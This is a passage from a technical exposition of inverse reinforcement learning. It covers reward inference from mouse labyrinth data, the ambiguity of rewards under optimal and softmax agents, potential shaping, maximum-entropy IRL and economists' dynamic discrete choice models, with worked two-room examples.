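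Transfer depends on preferences staying the same when the environment changes. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues found that Denmark could lower the tax on new cars and raise the tax on petrol in a way that would benefit most citizens, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce CO₂ emissions. This conclusion holds only if Danes want the same things from a car after the reform as before it. Rawat and Rust add that where past policies have varied enough, a summary of behaviour can also support some predictions, so transfer does not always require inferring rewards.

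The worms show how preferences can change while the environment stays the same. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, then tracked each one for an hour on a plate with a temperature gradient and no food. They modelled each worm as weighing reward against the effort of departing from the path it would otherwise drift along. For fed worms, the inferred value peaked at 20°C. For starved worms, it was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it. A reward inferred from fed worms would therefore send starved worms to the temperature they avoid. As with the gold coins in the maze, the learner would have to include hunger in the state.

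Even if the agent's preferences are stable, the learner has to find a reward that transfers. For example, a reward of +1 for following the observed policy transfers no better than the policy does.

### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

In neuroscience, researchers use IRL to find out what an animal wants, and they reproduce its behaviour mainly to check the answer. The best-studied case is an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, who let ten thirsty mice roam a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends), and a port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and inferred rewards from 80% of them.

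They assume that a mouse switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward function, and that the chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is. The reward can depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its present one. They also assume that the mice acted optimally for these rewards, because within the first hour the mice had begun to run the best routes from the entrance to the water. Their calculation still allows for some randomness in the mice's choices. The calculation alternates between estimating which mode the mouse was in at each moment and adjusting the rewards and switching probabilities to make the observed moves more likely.

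Ke and colleagues found that three modes fitted best. They called these modes "water", with a high reward at the port, "home", with a high reward at the entrance, and "explore", with rewards spread over the rest of the labyrinth. They had not told the algorithm where the water or the entrance was. In explore mode, a mouse at the port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense if no more water will come for 90 seconds. The model also predicted the remaining 20% of the trajectories better than IRL with a single reward function did.

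The experimenters knew that the mice were thirsty, which supports the inferred water reward. The explore reward has no such check, and the explore mode may partly include movements that the other two modes can't explain. Ke and colleagues did test their method on a simulated agent with known rewards, which alternated between seeking water and going home on a 5 × 5 grid. The full model recovered the rewards accurately, but versions that ignored the agent's previous location, or the effect of its present location on switching, did not. The data were the same each time, so the errors came from the behavioural model.

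Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, had already analysed the same mice with a model in which rewards change gradually. They found only two sets of rewards, for water and for home, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. They did find a reward for exploring in a second group of ten mice, which were not short of water and had no water port. These results don't necessarily contradict Ke and colleagues, because Ashwood and colleagues used a selection of short, similar trajectories. They acknowledge that their inferred rewards depend on assuming softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

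Sheng and colleagues analysed the mice again in 2026, using a neural network to keep track of each mouse's history. Like Ke and colleagues, they found three goals (water, home and exploration), but their method predicted unseen behaviour better, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73 (closer to zero is better). The agreement on three goals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sheng and colleagues set the number to three, partly to make the comparison easier.

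Brain recordings provide evidence about reward that doesn't come from behaviour. Ke and colleagues also studied mice that wandered around an empty arena without any explicit reward while researchers recorded their dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. They inferred five modes from 159 sequences of actions such as sniffing, grooming and running. The correlation between inferred reward and dopamine was 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the modes, but only 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04 in the others. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses data from the same experiment to infer a distribution of rewards, and reports that a skewed distribution is essential for capturing the dopamine signal. Earlier findings that dopamine signals are skewed had motivated this choice, so the match in shape is not very surprising.

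*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to mice hunting crickets and mice learning a labyrinth. The hunting mice switched between a few objectives during each trial, while the inferred rewards of the labyrinth mice changed as they learned. Learning complicates IRL because a mouse that hasn't found the water yet may behave like one that isn't thirsty. The behavioural model determines whether IRL attributes a change in behaviour to new wants or new knowledge. Ashwood and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their selection happened to leave out roughly the first 25 trajectories of each mouse.

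## Why do many reward functions make the same policy optimal?

Suppose the agent knows its environment, keeps the same preferences and always acts optimally, and the learner has seen what it does in every state. Even then, the learner can't determine the agent's reward function, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell work out exactly which ones do.

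### The condition a reward must meet

We first rename the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. In the two rooms, a₁ means "move" in A and "stay" in B, so it always leads to B. The other action, a₂, always leads to A. The transition probabilities for an action a form a matrix P_a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. So both rows of P_a₁ are (0, 1), and both rows of P_a₂ are (1, 0).

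The condition follows from the Bellman equations in three steps:

1. The value of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP_a₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value in any state, so R + γP_a₁V ≥ R + γP_aV for every action a. The reward for the present state appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves P_a₁V ≥ P_aV.
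3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality has to hold in each state separately. The rightmost factor, R, lists the reward for each state. The inverse matrix equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state from each starting state. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each state. The difference P_a₁ − P_a is the change in the probabilities of reaching each next state when the agent chooses a₁ instead of a. The whole product is therefore the expected value of the next state after a₁ minus the expected value of the next state after a.

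In the two rooms, the rows of the inverse matrix are (1, 9), the demonstrator's feature expectations from A, and (0, 10), the same totals from B. Both rows of P_a₁ − P_a₂ are (−1, 1), and multiplying (−1, 1) by the inverse gives (−1, 9 × −1 + 10) = (−1, 1). The condition is then −R(A) + R(B) ≥ 0 in both rooms, or

R(B) ≥ R(A)

If we plot R(A) on one axis and R(B) on the other, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour fill half of the plane. This half does not depend on the discount factor, so the learner would infer equally little from a patient agent and an impatient one.

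Some policies narrow down the possible reward functions more. Shuttling between the rooms forever is optimal only if R(A) = R(B), since otherwise the agent would do better to stay in the room it prefers. The same is true of staying in whichever room the agent starts in.

### Which changes to the reward make no difference?

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity about how to write a reward down from ambiguity caused by observing too little behaviour. The table shows both kinds. Every reward in the table makes going to B and staying there optimal.

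| Reward | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Same optimal policies in every environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 everywhere | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No, every policy becomes optimal |
| Original times 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Original plus 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Shaped by a potential | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | Yes, if the reward depends on the next state |
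| Moving costs 8 | 0 | −8 | 1 | −7 | No |

A constant reward fits any behaviour, because an agent that gets a reward of 5 whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. Observing an optimal agent therefore can't rule out a constant reward.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number only changes its units. Adding 3 to the reward in every state raises the value of every policy by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so it doesn't change their order. Amin and Singh prove that R and αR + c give the same optimal policies in every environment if α is positive. To treat such rewards as the same, they shift and rescale each non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. By this standard, the learner that estimated −3 for A and 5 for B was right, since its reward is the true one times 8, minus 3. Every reward with R(B) > R(A) becomes (0, 1) in this way, so with two states and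 rewards that ignore actions, the half-plane contains only one non-trivial preference.

### Potential shaping

The shaped reward in the table looks like a different preference. The agent gets 9 for entering B and nothing for being there, and pays 9 to leave. The change is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for going from s to s′ the amount

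F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and staying in B adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which cancels the original reward of 1.

To see why this can't change the best policy, add up the extra rewards along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the next one, and the same happens at every later step. After n steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain, and the second term shrinks to zero as n grows. So shaping lowers the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the policies keep their order. From B, the observed policy has a value of 10 − 10 = 0 under the shaped reward, and shuttling has a value of 5.26 − 10 = −4.74.

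Shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities. These affect which trajectories are likely, but the discounted extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) on every trajectory. Shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies, because the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −30 in every state adds 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3 at each step.

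According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to speed up reinforcement learning by giving an agent extra rewards for progress, which can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. The two rooms have the same problem if the agent gets a bonus of 3 for entering B and no penalty for leaving. Starting from B, moving back and forth between the rooms is then worth 19.5, while staying in B is worth 10.

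Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that any other addition to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one knows more about the environment. Their proof assumes a rich set of possible transitions. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) obtain a similar result under weaker assumptions. They treat shaping as a gradient, so the total it adds depends only on where a path starts and ends, as a hiker's net climb does. They also give a rule for choosing a single reward from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping.

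The guarantee for "any dynamics" covers only a penalty that depends on the next state, not one that depends on the action. If we use the optimal values as the potential, so that Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, the shaped reward is 0 when the agent follows its policy and −0.9 when it departs from it. This resembles the reward for following the observed policy, which doesn't transfer to a new environment. The difference appears if "move" and "stay" swap their effects. If the penalty in A is for ending up in A again, the agent chooses "stay" and reaches B, but if the penalty is for choosing "stay", the agent chooses "move" and remains in A.

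### Changes too small to alter the best action

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row represents a real difference in what the agent wants. If each move adds −8 to the reward, going from A to B is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and waiting a step first is worth 0.9, so the agent still goes at once. The policy stays optimal if each move adds anything from −9 to about 0.47. The learner therefore can't tell from seeing the agent go to B and stay there whether it finds moving pleasant, neutral or exhausting.

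The difference would affect the agent's behaviour in another environment. Suppose B always sends the agent back to A after one step. An agent with no penalty for moving would keep returning to B, while one with a penalty of 8 for each trip would stay in A.

Amin and Singh describe a similar case in which an agent takes the shortest route to a square x from every part of a grid. The only reward might be at x, or there might also be a smaller one at another square, y, which the agent collects when y lies on a shortest route. Both reward functions make the same policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task, which include more than shaping and rescaling. So the feasible reward set for one environment is larger than the set of rewards that would lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

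### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell responded to the ambiguity by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Among the rewards that meet their condition, with no entry larger in size than R_max, they maximise

Σ_s min over a ≠ a₁ of [ (P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ] − λ‖R‖₁

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The sum measures how much better the observed action is than the next-best one, added up over all states. The other term penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours a reward that is zero in most states. The limit R_max is necessary because otherwise doubling the reward would double the score. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

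In the two rooms, with R_max = 1, the score is

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

The best reward is −1 in A and 1 in B if λ is less than 2, and 0 in both if λ is more than 2. The true reward, 0 in A and 1 in B, is among the best only when λ is exactly 2, and then it ties with others. The answer (−1, 1) is harmless here because it is the true reward doubled and lowered by 1, but (0, 0) would mean that the agent has no preferences. Which of the two the learner gets depends on λ, the penalty it set.

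Ng and Russell call their criteria "natural heuristics", but one can question why an agent's preferences should be strong and concentrated in a few states. A person who mildly prefers tea to coffee will choose tea just as reliably as someone who can't stand coffee. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Ng and Russell chose the criteria to obtain a unique solution. One can also interpret the penalty as a Bayesian prior that favours small rewards, but the prior needs a justification.

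Amin and Singh tested the program on a 10 × 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They made 100 mazes by placing walls at random and tried a range of penalties in each. Even the best combination got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average, over half the largest reward. The learner already had access to the agent's full policy, so more recordings from the same maze would not have helped.

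Some environments also have no gap to maximise. For the agent that shuttles between the rooms, the only rewards that fit are equal in A and B, so "move" is never strictly better than "stay". With any positive penalty, the program returns zero for both rooms. Komanduru and Honorio show that if there is no strict gap and the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, the slightest error can change which rewards fit, and no finite amount of data is guaranteed to be enough.

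They propose a different program for problems that do have a gap. It finds the smallest reward, measured by the sum of absolute values, for which the observed action beats every alternative by at least 1. In the two rooms, this still leaves a tie between (0, 1), (−1, 0) and every reward in between. But the method guarantees that, given enough data, the reward also fits the true environment. For n states and k actions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β², where β is the largest gap that a reward of total size 1 can achieve. The constants are so large that the formula gives about 27 million samples for the two rooms, at 95% confidence and with an equal chance of starting in either room, even though someone could guess the rules after trying each action once in each room.

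### Estimating the whole set

The alternative is to choose no single reward and estimate the feasible reward set itself. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for every reward in it. They state it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, it becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − C(s, a)

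V can be any function of the state. C(s, a) is zero for the actions the agent takes, and zero or positive for those it doesn't.

The terms in V are potential shaping applied to a reward of zero, with −V as the potential. By themselves they make every policy optimal, as MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) notes. Only C, the value lost by each mistake, therefore determines what the agent should do. Under the original reward in the two rooms, the two mistakes, staying in A and leaving B, each lose 0.9. If moving carries a penalty of 8, staying in A loses only 0.1 while leaving B loses 16.1. The learner can tell from the observed behaviour which actions are mistakes, but not how bad they are.

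If an optimal agent takes two actions in the same state, both must be optimal, whether it divides its choices equally or 99 to 1. How often it takes each one therefore doesn't help us infer its reward function. With a softmax agent, the frequencies are useful evidence because they depend on how much better one action is than another.

To measure error, Metelli and colleagues compare the estimated set with the true one. The two sets are within ε of each other if every reward in either has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε in every state, action and step. They let the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state at will, which is more than most learners can do. With S states, A actions, H steps and a chance of failure δ, the number of samples that any method needs in the worst case is at least of the order of

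(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

A method that samples every combination equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the amount of data needed, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight, or by four if the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

Metelli and colleagues have shown how the difficulty grows, but the number of samples needed is known less precisely. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with an error of 0.1 and 97% confidence, the lower bound is about 117,000 samples and the upper bound for equal sampling is about 36 billion. These bounds are too far apart to be much help in deciding how much data to collect for an experiment of this size.

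These results also require rewards that can vary with the state, the action and the step. With simpler rewards, such as those that depend only on the state, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can abruptly change the set of compatible rewards. Suppose a demonstrator presses a button that leads to B with probability 50.1% and to A otherwise, when another button would have given even odds. The learner can infer that B is at least as good as A. But if it estimates the probability of B as 49.9%, it will infer the opposite. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example and show that requiring a minimum gap between the best action and the others can leave the estimated set empty.

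Most learners have only a fixed collection of recordings. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports research showing that such a learner can at best find a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger set that contains it. The gap between these two sets reflects what the recordings leave out.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can narrow the set of reward functions further, if the learner knows a limit on how much reward the mistakes lose. An agent that waits one step in A before going to B loses 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)) compared with going straight there. If the learner knows that this loss is at most 0.9, then R(B) can exceed R(A) by at most 1. Combined with the optimal agent's behaviour, this reduces the half-plane to a strip. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that estimating the set takes more data when suboptimal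 demonstrators are included than with a single optimal demonstrator.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. For each demonstrator, they find the rewards under which its loss stays within a declared limit, then keep only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the set. They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often.

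Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the declared limits when nobody knows them. The set still contains a reward that is the same everywhere. To get a usable reward, they choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random. Ng and Russell took a similar approach.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three kinds of ways to choose a reward from the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour. A learner can use any reward in the set, plan for the worst one, or average over the set. They favour averaging and derive a formula for the average reward. Because the feasible set is unbounded, they first have to restrict it to a bounded subset, and the average depends on which subset they choose.

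In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the ambiguity by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, which they choose based on how uncertain the reward still is. They prove a bound on the data needed to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and the bound's rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics the learner can choose from.

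## What more does an agent that chooses with some randomness reveal?

A learner who watches an optimal agent finds out which room the agent prefers but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more, provided it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. If it ends up in A on four steps out of ten, A can't be much worse than B. If it ends up there once in a hundred steps, A is probably a lot worse. To infer rewards from these frequencies, the learner needs an exact rule linking the two, usually softmax.

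### From rewards to frequencies

One way to arrive at softmax is to suppose that the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. The bonus depends on the entropy of the policy, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is in state s. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it tosses a fair coin between two. The agent then maximises

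E[ Σ γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t) + λH(π(· | s_t)) ) ]

where λ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Let V(s) be the highest total the agent can expect from state s, bonuses included, and let Q(s, a) be the same total if it takes action a first. In each state the agent chooses probabilities m(a), which must sum to 1, to maximise

Σ m(a) [ Q(s, a) − λ log m(a) ]

At the best choice, the agent gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one action to another. So the derivative, Q(s, a) − λ log m(a) − λ, must be the same for every action, which gives the softmax policy:

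π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Putting these probabilities back into the sum gives V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), and therefore

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The left side is something the learner can observe. As λ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes optimal.

In the two rooms, let the rewards depend only on the state and let λ = 1. The agent has the same two destinations from either room, so V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A), and the log-odds of being in B next are

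0.9 × (R(B) − R(A))

If B is better by 0.5, the log-odds are 0.45 and the agent is in B next with probability 0.61. If B is better by 1, as in the original example, the probability is 0.71. The learner can therefore infer the difference from the frequency, which reduces the half-plane of possible rewards to a line. It can't infer the level of the rewards, because adding 3 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

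The learner can't infer the scale of the rewards either unless it knows the temperature λ. The log-odds of choosing B over A are 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A))/λ, so log-odds of 0.45 fit a reward difference of 0.5 with λ = 1 and a difference of 5 with λ = 10. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and expressing all rewards in those units. Rewards expressed this way are hard to compare between people, because someone who chooses B more consistently than a neighbour may want it more or may just be less erratic.

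The method also needs the agent to make some mistakes while the learner is watching. If B is better by 10, the agent visits A about once for every 8,100 visits to B. A learner who watches a thousand steps will probably see no visits to A after the start, and will know little more than if the agent were optimal.

### What the frequencies leave open

The learner could recover the difference because the reward depended only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, much more remains open. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward

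f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

makes π the softmax policy and v its value function, and that no other reward does both. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that v is the value function. Then Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), which simplifies to λ log π(a | s) + v(s).
2. Put this into the formula for V. The result is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which is just v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that a value function must satisfy.
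3. No other function satisfies it. Let g(s) be the gap between some other solution and v, divided by λ. The equation makes exp(g(s)) an average of terms no larger than exp(γ × the largest gap). The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest gap can't be negative.
4. The softmax policy is exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), which equals π(a | s).

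The formula also covers every reward that fits the policy, since any such reward has a value function that can serve as v.

We can get the same answer by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The k probabilities in each state sum to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent, and the learner observes n(k − 1) independent probabilities in total. That leaves n unknowns, one v(s) for each state. In the two rooms, the learner has two independent probabilities from which to find four rewards.

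The terms in v are potential shaping again, and they remain even when the agent chooses with some randomness. But the randomness does reveal how much is lost by each mistake. In the corresponding formula for an optimal agent, the learner knew only that this loss, C(s, a), was zero or positive. Here −λ log π(a | s) replaces C(s, a), and the learner can estimate it by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state.

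### When the reward depends only on the state

If the reward doesn't depend on the action, v has to make f(s, a) the same for every action in a state. This usually imposes more equations than unknowns, so the agent's behaviour can show that the assumption is false. In the two-room example, the assumption requires the agent to be equally likely to be in B next whichever room it is in now. Suppose it leaves A half the time but stays in B 90% of the time. No reward on states alone fits this, but adding a penalty for moving does. The log-odds of being in B next are 0 from A and 2.20 from B. They differ by twice the penalty, so the penalty is 1.10 per move. B's reward is then 0.71 higher than A's.

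A state-only reward that fits may still not be unique. Cao and colleagues show that it is unique up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value. Two examples show how this condition can fail.

Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C, and two buttons. One button always leads to B, and the other leads to A or C with equal probability. If the agent presses both equally often, rewards of 0, 0 and 0 for A, B and C fit its behaviour, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The agent never gets to choose between A and C, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers.

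Now suppose there are no buttons, but the agent must return to a hall after each visit to A or B. Its choices in the hall show how much it prefers B to A, but not how either compares with the hall. Adding 9 to the hall's reward and subtracting 10 from each room's reward changes nothing, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The learner therefore cannot tell whether the agent would stay in the hall if it could.

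When the outcome of every action is certain, the condition can be checked by tracing routes. Two states are linked if the agent can go directly to either of them from the same state. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The original two rooms meet this condition, since the agent can go to A or B from either, but the hall is not linked to the rooms.

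Fu and colleagues had given a similar condition in 2018, although Cao and colleagues find it imprecise about the choice of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. Fu and colleagues also introduced adversarial IRL, a method that resembles GAIL but builds shaping into the discriminator. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains, the discriminator gives each step a score, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h to absorb the shaping. It then compares the exponential of the score with the probability that the learner's own policy takes the action. After perfect training the two are equal, so the score is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. A perfectly trained GAIL discriminator retains less than this, but a learner could also find the demonstrator's action probabilities by counting the demonstrator's actions.

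Kang shows that g is the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, links connect all the states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If g may depend on the action, all the rewards in the general formula fit again.

A deadline can also help the learner identify the rewards. Kim and co-authors (not the group that studied shortcuts on a grid) proved this in 2021 for agents with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout. Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent in A has two decisions left, with rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B and nothing after the second decision. The second decision is a coin toss, because its result no longer matters, but on the first the agent still moves to B with probability 0.71. In general, the last decision shows how the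 agent values the actions themselves, and the one before shows how it values the rooms they lead to. In this example the two together determine all four rewards up to a constant, even if rewards may depend on actions. But the learner has to see many such runs, and the agent has to know when each run will end.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

The best-known method built on softmax choice is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it matches the demonstrator's feature totals. Many policies can match them, so it selects the one with the most entropy, which is a softmax policy for some weighted sum of the features.

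To match the agent that waits one step in A before going to B, Abbeel and Ng's learner stayed in A for ever with probability 0.1. The maximum-entropy learner goes to B with probability 0.9 at every step, which gives the same totals without getting stuck in A. This policy corresponds to a reward that is 2.44 higher in B than in A. That number is not a reliable measure of the demonstrator's preferences, because the demonstrator always waited exactly one step and wasn't choosing at random.

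Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the method as a contest:

min over R of max over π of [ value of π under R − value of the demonstrator under R + λ × entropy of π ]

The learner looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best softmax policy. With unlimited data, this is provably equivalent to maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. With limited data, the two methods are still equivalent if actions have deterministic outcomes. If outcomes are random, lucky and unlucky transitions in the recordings make the two methods give different results. The first method is then safer because its optimization problem is still convex, with no false optima to get stuck in, while the maximum likelihood problem may not be.

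They also show that if the learner places no restriction on the reward, choosing the best reward is equivalent to choosing the best-fitting policy, and one solution is λ log π(a | s). IRL then amounts to behavioural cloning followed by taking a scaled logarithm of the policy. Any advantage over cloning must come from what the learner assumes about the reward, such as that it is a weighted sum of a few features.

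The original method gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. Cao and colleagues argue that this tacitly assumes a myopic agent, which considers only the immediate reward. That seems too strong when outcomes are certain. With two decisions, no discounting and a reward of 1 in B, trajectories that pass through B get e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of those that don't, so the agent does look ahead. The formula is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. If a door opens half the time and B lies behind it, the formula gives extra weight to the trajectories in which it opened, as if the agent could control whether it opens. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, averages over chance outcomes instead and leads to the softmax agent described above.

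### The economists' version

Economists reached the same model earlier, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Each time their agent chooses, every action has a bonus or penalty that the agent can see and the learner can't, and the agent takes whichever action is best at that moment rather than randomising. Rust's 1987 model draws these shocks from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. If going to B is better by 0.45 before the shocks, the shocks favour A by more than 0.45 in 39% of cases, so the agent goes to B with probability 0.61. Kang proves that with suitably scaled shocks the two models give exactly the same behaviour for the same reward, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

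They are still different accounts of the agent. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies, and think it more natural that people have reasons an observer can't see. The difference matters to an apprentice. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1 and the agent goes to B with probability 0.71. If its visits to A are mistakes, it earns 6.4 from a start in A, and an apprentice that always goes to B does better, with 9. If it visits A for good private reasons, it earns 12.4 once we count the shocks, and the apprentice that always goes to B does worse.

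Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, had also shown that choices do not determine the reward. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar's result is essentially the one that Cao and colleagues later stated for entropy-regularised agents. The economists' standard remedy is to choose an "anchor" action in each state and declare its reward known, usually zero. This adds n equations, exactly the number missing. At the anchor action a₀, with λ = 1, the value function must satisfy

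V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s)

This has a single solution, from which the learner can compute every other reward.

In the two-room example, suppose "stay" is the anchor and the agent goes to B with probability 0.71. Then V(A) = 1.24/0.1 = 12.4 and V(B) = 0.34/0.1 = 3.4. The rewards are 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back, which is the shaped reward from the previous section. These rewards fit the agent's behaviour perfectly, but they are not its true rewards.

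Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about the environment in which the agent was observed, but the warning applies as soon as that environment changes. Suppose someone locks the door, so "move" leaves the agent in A. The real agent now has no reason to prefer either action and chooses each half the time. The anchored model still assigns a reward of 9 to each attempt to move, so it predicts that the agent will try to move more than 99.9% of the time. An anchor is safe to use if its reward is known, as it might be for declining an offer when declining has no consequences.

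There are other ways to pick one reward. Van der Laan and colleagues allow the learner to fix the average reward in each state under any reference policy, of which an anchor is a special case. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. For the same agent, the candidates are:

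| Choice of reward | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only (the true reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Anchor: staying earns 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Smallest average square | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

Every row gives the same policy. Least squares always gives a single answer, but there is no particular reason why an agent's preferences should have the smallest average square.

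### What a learner can estimate, and how fast

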